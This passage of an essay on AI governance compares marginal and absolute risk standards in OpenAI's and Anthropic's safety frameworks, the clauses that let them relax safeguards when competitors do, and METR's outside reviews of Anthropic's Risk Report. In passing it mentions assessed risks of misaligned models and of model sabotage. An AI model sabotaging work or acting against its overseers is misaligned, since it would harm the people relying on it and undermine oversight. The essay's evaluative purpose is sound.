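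Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that its precautions would not have prevented the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

Another reply is that total risk changes with technology whichever measure a developer uses. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a permanently fixed standard ignores changes in real-world threats, some of them unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, a developer that uses 2023 as its baseline may attribute to a new model danger that the equipment caused. A comparison with today's world without modern AI would avoid this error. Nobody can observe that world directly, but a control group with current tools and no AI approximates it.

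This reply is a good reason to choose the fixed baseline carefully, but it doesn't solve the problem of accumulating risk, because a moving baseline doesn't show when AI itself is raising the total. If the baseline includes a company's own earlier models, the company may even benefit from the rise, because each release makes the next one look safer.

### Fixed baselines, caps and reporting both figures

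A cumulative cap limits the total increase in risk, as with the sixth release in the invented example, while a fixed baseline only makes the increase visible. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed standards could hold back a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to them without industry-wide or international standards. If only one company observed the cap, its competitors could use up the allowance and continue past it.

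Even with a shared cap, someone would have to decide which developers may use the remaining risk allowance. Under a first-come, first-served rule, five careless releases could block a sixth that offered far greater benefits for the same added risk. Developers of hosted models could free up some of the allowance by strengthening their safeguards or withdrawing old models, but open-weight developers could not. A cap stated as a probability also requires the absolute risk estimates that marginal comparisons were meant to avoid.

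*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the required safeguards and other responses specified in advance. Enough small increases would then put a model in a higher tier, unless assessors measured the harm only against the newest models. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be more open about the factors behind a risk and be prepared to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Starting to prepare only then could be too late, especially if the models responsible are open-weight.

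The Frontier Model Forum suggests a weaker commitment, in which developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to do the same. This would discourage any one developer from having laxer standards than the others, but it would not stop total risk from rising as developers released more capable models under the same standards.

Reporting both figures is easier than agreeing on a cap. In the invented example, the developer of the tenth model would report that it adds 0.2 points and that AI has added 2.0 points in total. Where probabilities are too uncertain to report, developers could publish test results that compare the model with both a fixed control group and the best available models.

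OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss by asking whether the model could reach its High threshold and whether it advanced what open models could do. Mowshowitz called this the right rule "if you must go down this road", provided that different answers would have stopped the release. The absolute threshold matters most here because it can stop a series of small increases, but it depends on the quality of the tests. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biological evaluations but still saw a roughly 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have reached the High threshold. Greenblatt nevertheless thought the release made the world safer on balance.

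Developers can also assess their models together instead of one release at a time. Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3 of its safety policy evaluates the catastrophic risks from the company's AI systems, taking account of their capabilities and its safeguards. Such a report can show whether risk has risen across several of the company's own releases, but not the total risk from all developers. Williams and colleagues think that total is more likely to rise gradually if no regulator or other body monitors it.

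## Company rules that depend on competitors, and how outsiders check them

When no regulator limits total risk, each developer decides what to do if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that let them loosen their own requirements in that case. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on a second model prevent less harm if attackers can already use the competitor's model.

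### OpenAI's clause

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity, can be released only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, also needs these safeguards during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

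A section headed "Marginal risk" adds an exception. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It sets itself three conditions:

1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
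3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The third condition is a weak limit without the first. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 65% and still be more protective than the competitor, although its filters would then miss 35 dangerous requests in 100 instead of one. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. Mowshowitz found the clause understandable but easy to abuse.

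Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model, the highest level on its scale, if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

A competitor's release can't change whether a model reaches High in biology, because OpenAI measures that threshold against the tools of 2021. But it can change what OpenAI does next, even without the exception. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to this ordinary judgement, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

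OpenAI may change or drop the clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level, the first OpenAI model to reach it.

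### How Anthropic's exception became its starting point

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had a rule about competitors since the first version, but the rule has changed a great deal.

| Version | When competitors matter | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments |
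| 2.0, October 2024 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Other developers have not adopted the measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone |

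Anthropic's 2024 clause no longer required an emergency. Anthropic justified it by arguing that the added risk "attributable to us would be small", which is a marginal risk argument. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the clause didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than the competitor.

The clause was also easy to miss. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was in a footnote. Meanwhile, the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to.

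Version 3 dropped that language and split the policy in two. Anthropic commits to some measures whatever others do, such as keeping at least its current protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, including security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of default. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

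The default matters even when developers' preferences stay the same. Suppose two developers are each willing to pay for strict security if the other does. Both will stay strict if they start that way and relax only when the other relaxes. But if they start lax and each tightens only when the other does, they can stay lax indefinitely. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable, but some developer still has to adopt the better safeguards first.

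### Whether stopping alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, bases its justification on a collective action problem, in which what makes sense for each developer separately can leave everyone worse off. Catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the rest went ahead with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to "advance the public benefit". The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

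The first part of the argument is hard to dispute, since no single developer controls total risk. The claim that a pause would make things worse is much harder to support. It holds only if the safety research and influence a company keeps by continuing reduce risk by more than its models add, including any risk it adds by making competitors hurry. Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing this about itself, and any other developer could believe the same about itself.

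Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but see a drawback to dropping the pause. They think a company that actually stopped would credibly signal that it thought the risks were serious, and might prompt governments to solve the problem, while a report that finds unacceptable risk but still defends deployment won't have that effect. They also think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

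Their first reaction to version 3 was "rather negative", but it became more positive as they worked through the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise along with the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. So they prefer a company that is open about its constraints, and they value the new reports that version 3 introduced.

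Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The disagreement is partly about what to compare version 3 with, so both views can be right. Williams and Freund compare it with what Anthropic would realistically have done under the old policy, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic had led people to expect.

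Anthropic provided a partial test of the argument on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

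That fits the claim that one developer can do little about the overall pace. It is weak evidence that stopping alone is harmful, because Anthropic would probably lose little of its position in a six-week delay but might lose a lot in a year-long pause. The estimate also measures time rather than risk, and six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. A delay shared by all the leading developers would presumably postpone those capabilities by much more than three days.

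The policy didn't require this delay. According to Anthropic (2026), an April clarification made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. So it can still slow down alone, but outsiders have no rule for predicting when it will.

### What Anthropic asks of itself in return

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited.

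If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. If marginal analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve.

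An extra requirement makes sense here, because an argument from marginal risk is most tempting when absolute risk is high. But Anthropic largely decides whether the requirement applies, because it estimates the absolute risk itself, the approval rule doesn't define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

The ratings are also imprecise. The August report rated the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz says he would be inclined to call it "medium", and notes that nobody has a strict definition of these words. He likes that the report covers both absolute and marginal risk, and says he was wrong to be sceptical of such reports. But it left him slightly less confident that risk was low, because he had expected stronger arguments.

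Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only when the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and has redactions that keep readers from judging its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. It had not requested one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time.

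### What a company would need to know about its competitors

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to lower its safeguards because of a competitor must check whether the competitor's model has the dangerous capability, whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering the company's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

Assessing a model's capabilities is difficult even for the company that developed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. If it overestimates the competitor's model, it lowers its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist. An outsider checking the decision would want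 both models tested in the same way, with refusals removed, which requires the competitor's cooperation if its model is closed.

Safeguards are harder to see than capabilities. A user can see that a model refuses a question, but not how the company monitors accounts, what it removed from the training data or how fast it reacts to new ways around its filters. Companies keep some of this secret for good security reasons. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so a missing filter doesn't prove that a model is less safe. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

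To assess the effect on total risk, a company would have to define a "meaningful" or "small" increase and say which safeguards it can relax without exceeding that limit. Which ones it can relax depends on how attackers and users behave, including whether they know about the competitor's model and would switch to it. No developer has this information for the whole market, and an outsider who sees only one company's records has less. Published safety frameworks don't explain how companies do any of the three checks.

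Companies under competitive pressure are also likely to err in their own favor, since they have reasons to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others. Even if the checks were accurate, the least responsible developer would set the standard, because several companies could lower their safeguards at once after one developer did. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. A company that weakens its safeguards may also face legal trouble, since it would be hard to claim that a harm was unforeseeable after taking precautions against it.

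### What European rules allow

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act lets a developer use competitors as its baseline. The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, treats safety and security measures separately. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6, on security, as permitting a comparison with open models, which makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing weights if equally capable ones are free to download. They find it less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for safety measures such as refusals and monitoring.

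OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to meet the Code and a Californian law. Its deployment rule makes no exception for what competitors do. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI could still consider other models when deciding what risk is acceptable, but a competitor's weak safeguards would not by themselves satisfy the rule. The document also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

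### What outside reviewers have judged

The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

Anthropic gave METR a lot of unpublished material, including its survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. METR also had, from an earlier review, answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of the report with five passages that are not in the public one. In exchange, Anthropic could redact sensitive details or veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to remove the general veto in future.

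METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence didn't establish it. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

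Five employees initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR recommended a larger survey, more neutral wording and an option for chances below 1%.

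METR also objected to the reasoning. It said AI could greatly speed up research before replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. It also said Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that dangerous automation would appear there first.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. An earlier review, METR (2026), called the risk of sabotage by the same model "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident in that judgment too without the weeks of uneventful public use.

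This kind of evidence appears only after a release, too late to inform the decision. That may be tolerable for a hosted model, because the company can still withdraw it or add safeguards. If the company has released the weights openly, it can't undo that decision. If only the company's own staff use the model, outsiders have no public record to consult.

Both reviews assessed absolute risk. In the one on automated research, METR also accepted that the risk across the industry would be very low if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a stricter test than marginal risk, because Anthropic can't excuse its own contribution by pointing to other developers. But it doesn't measure the industry's actual total risk, since other developers may be less careful. METR's 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss study covered only the testing method. None of the three reviews tested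 a developer's claim that its release added little to the risk from competitors' models.
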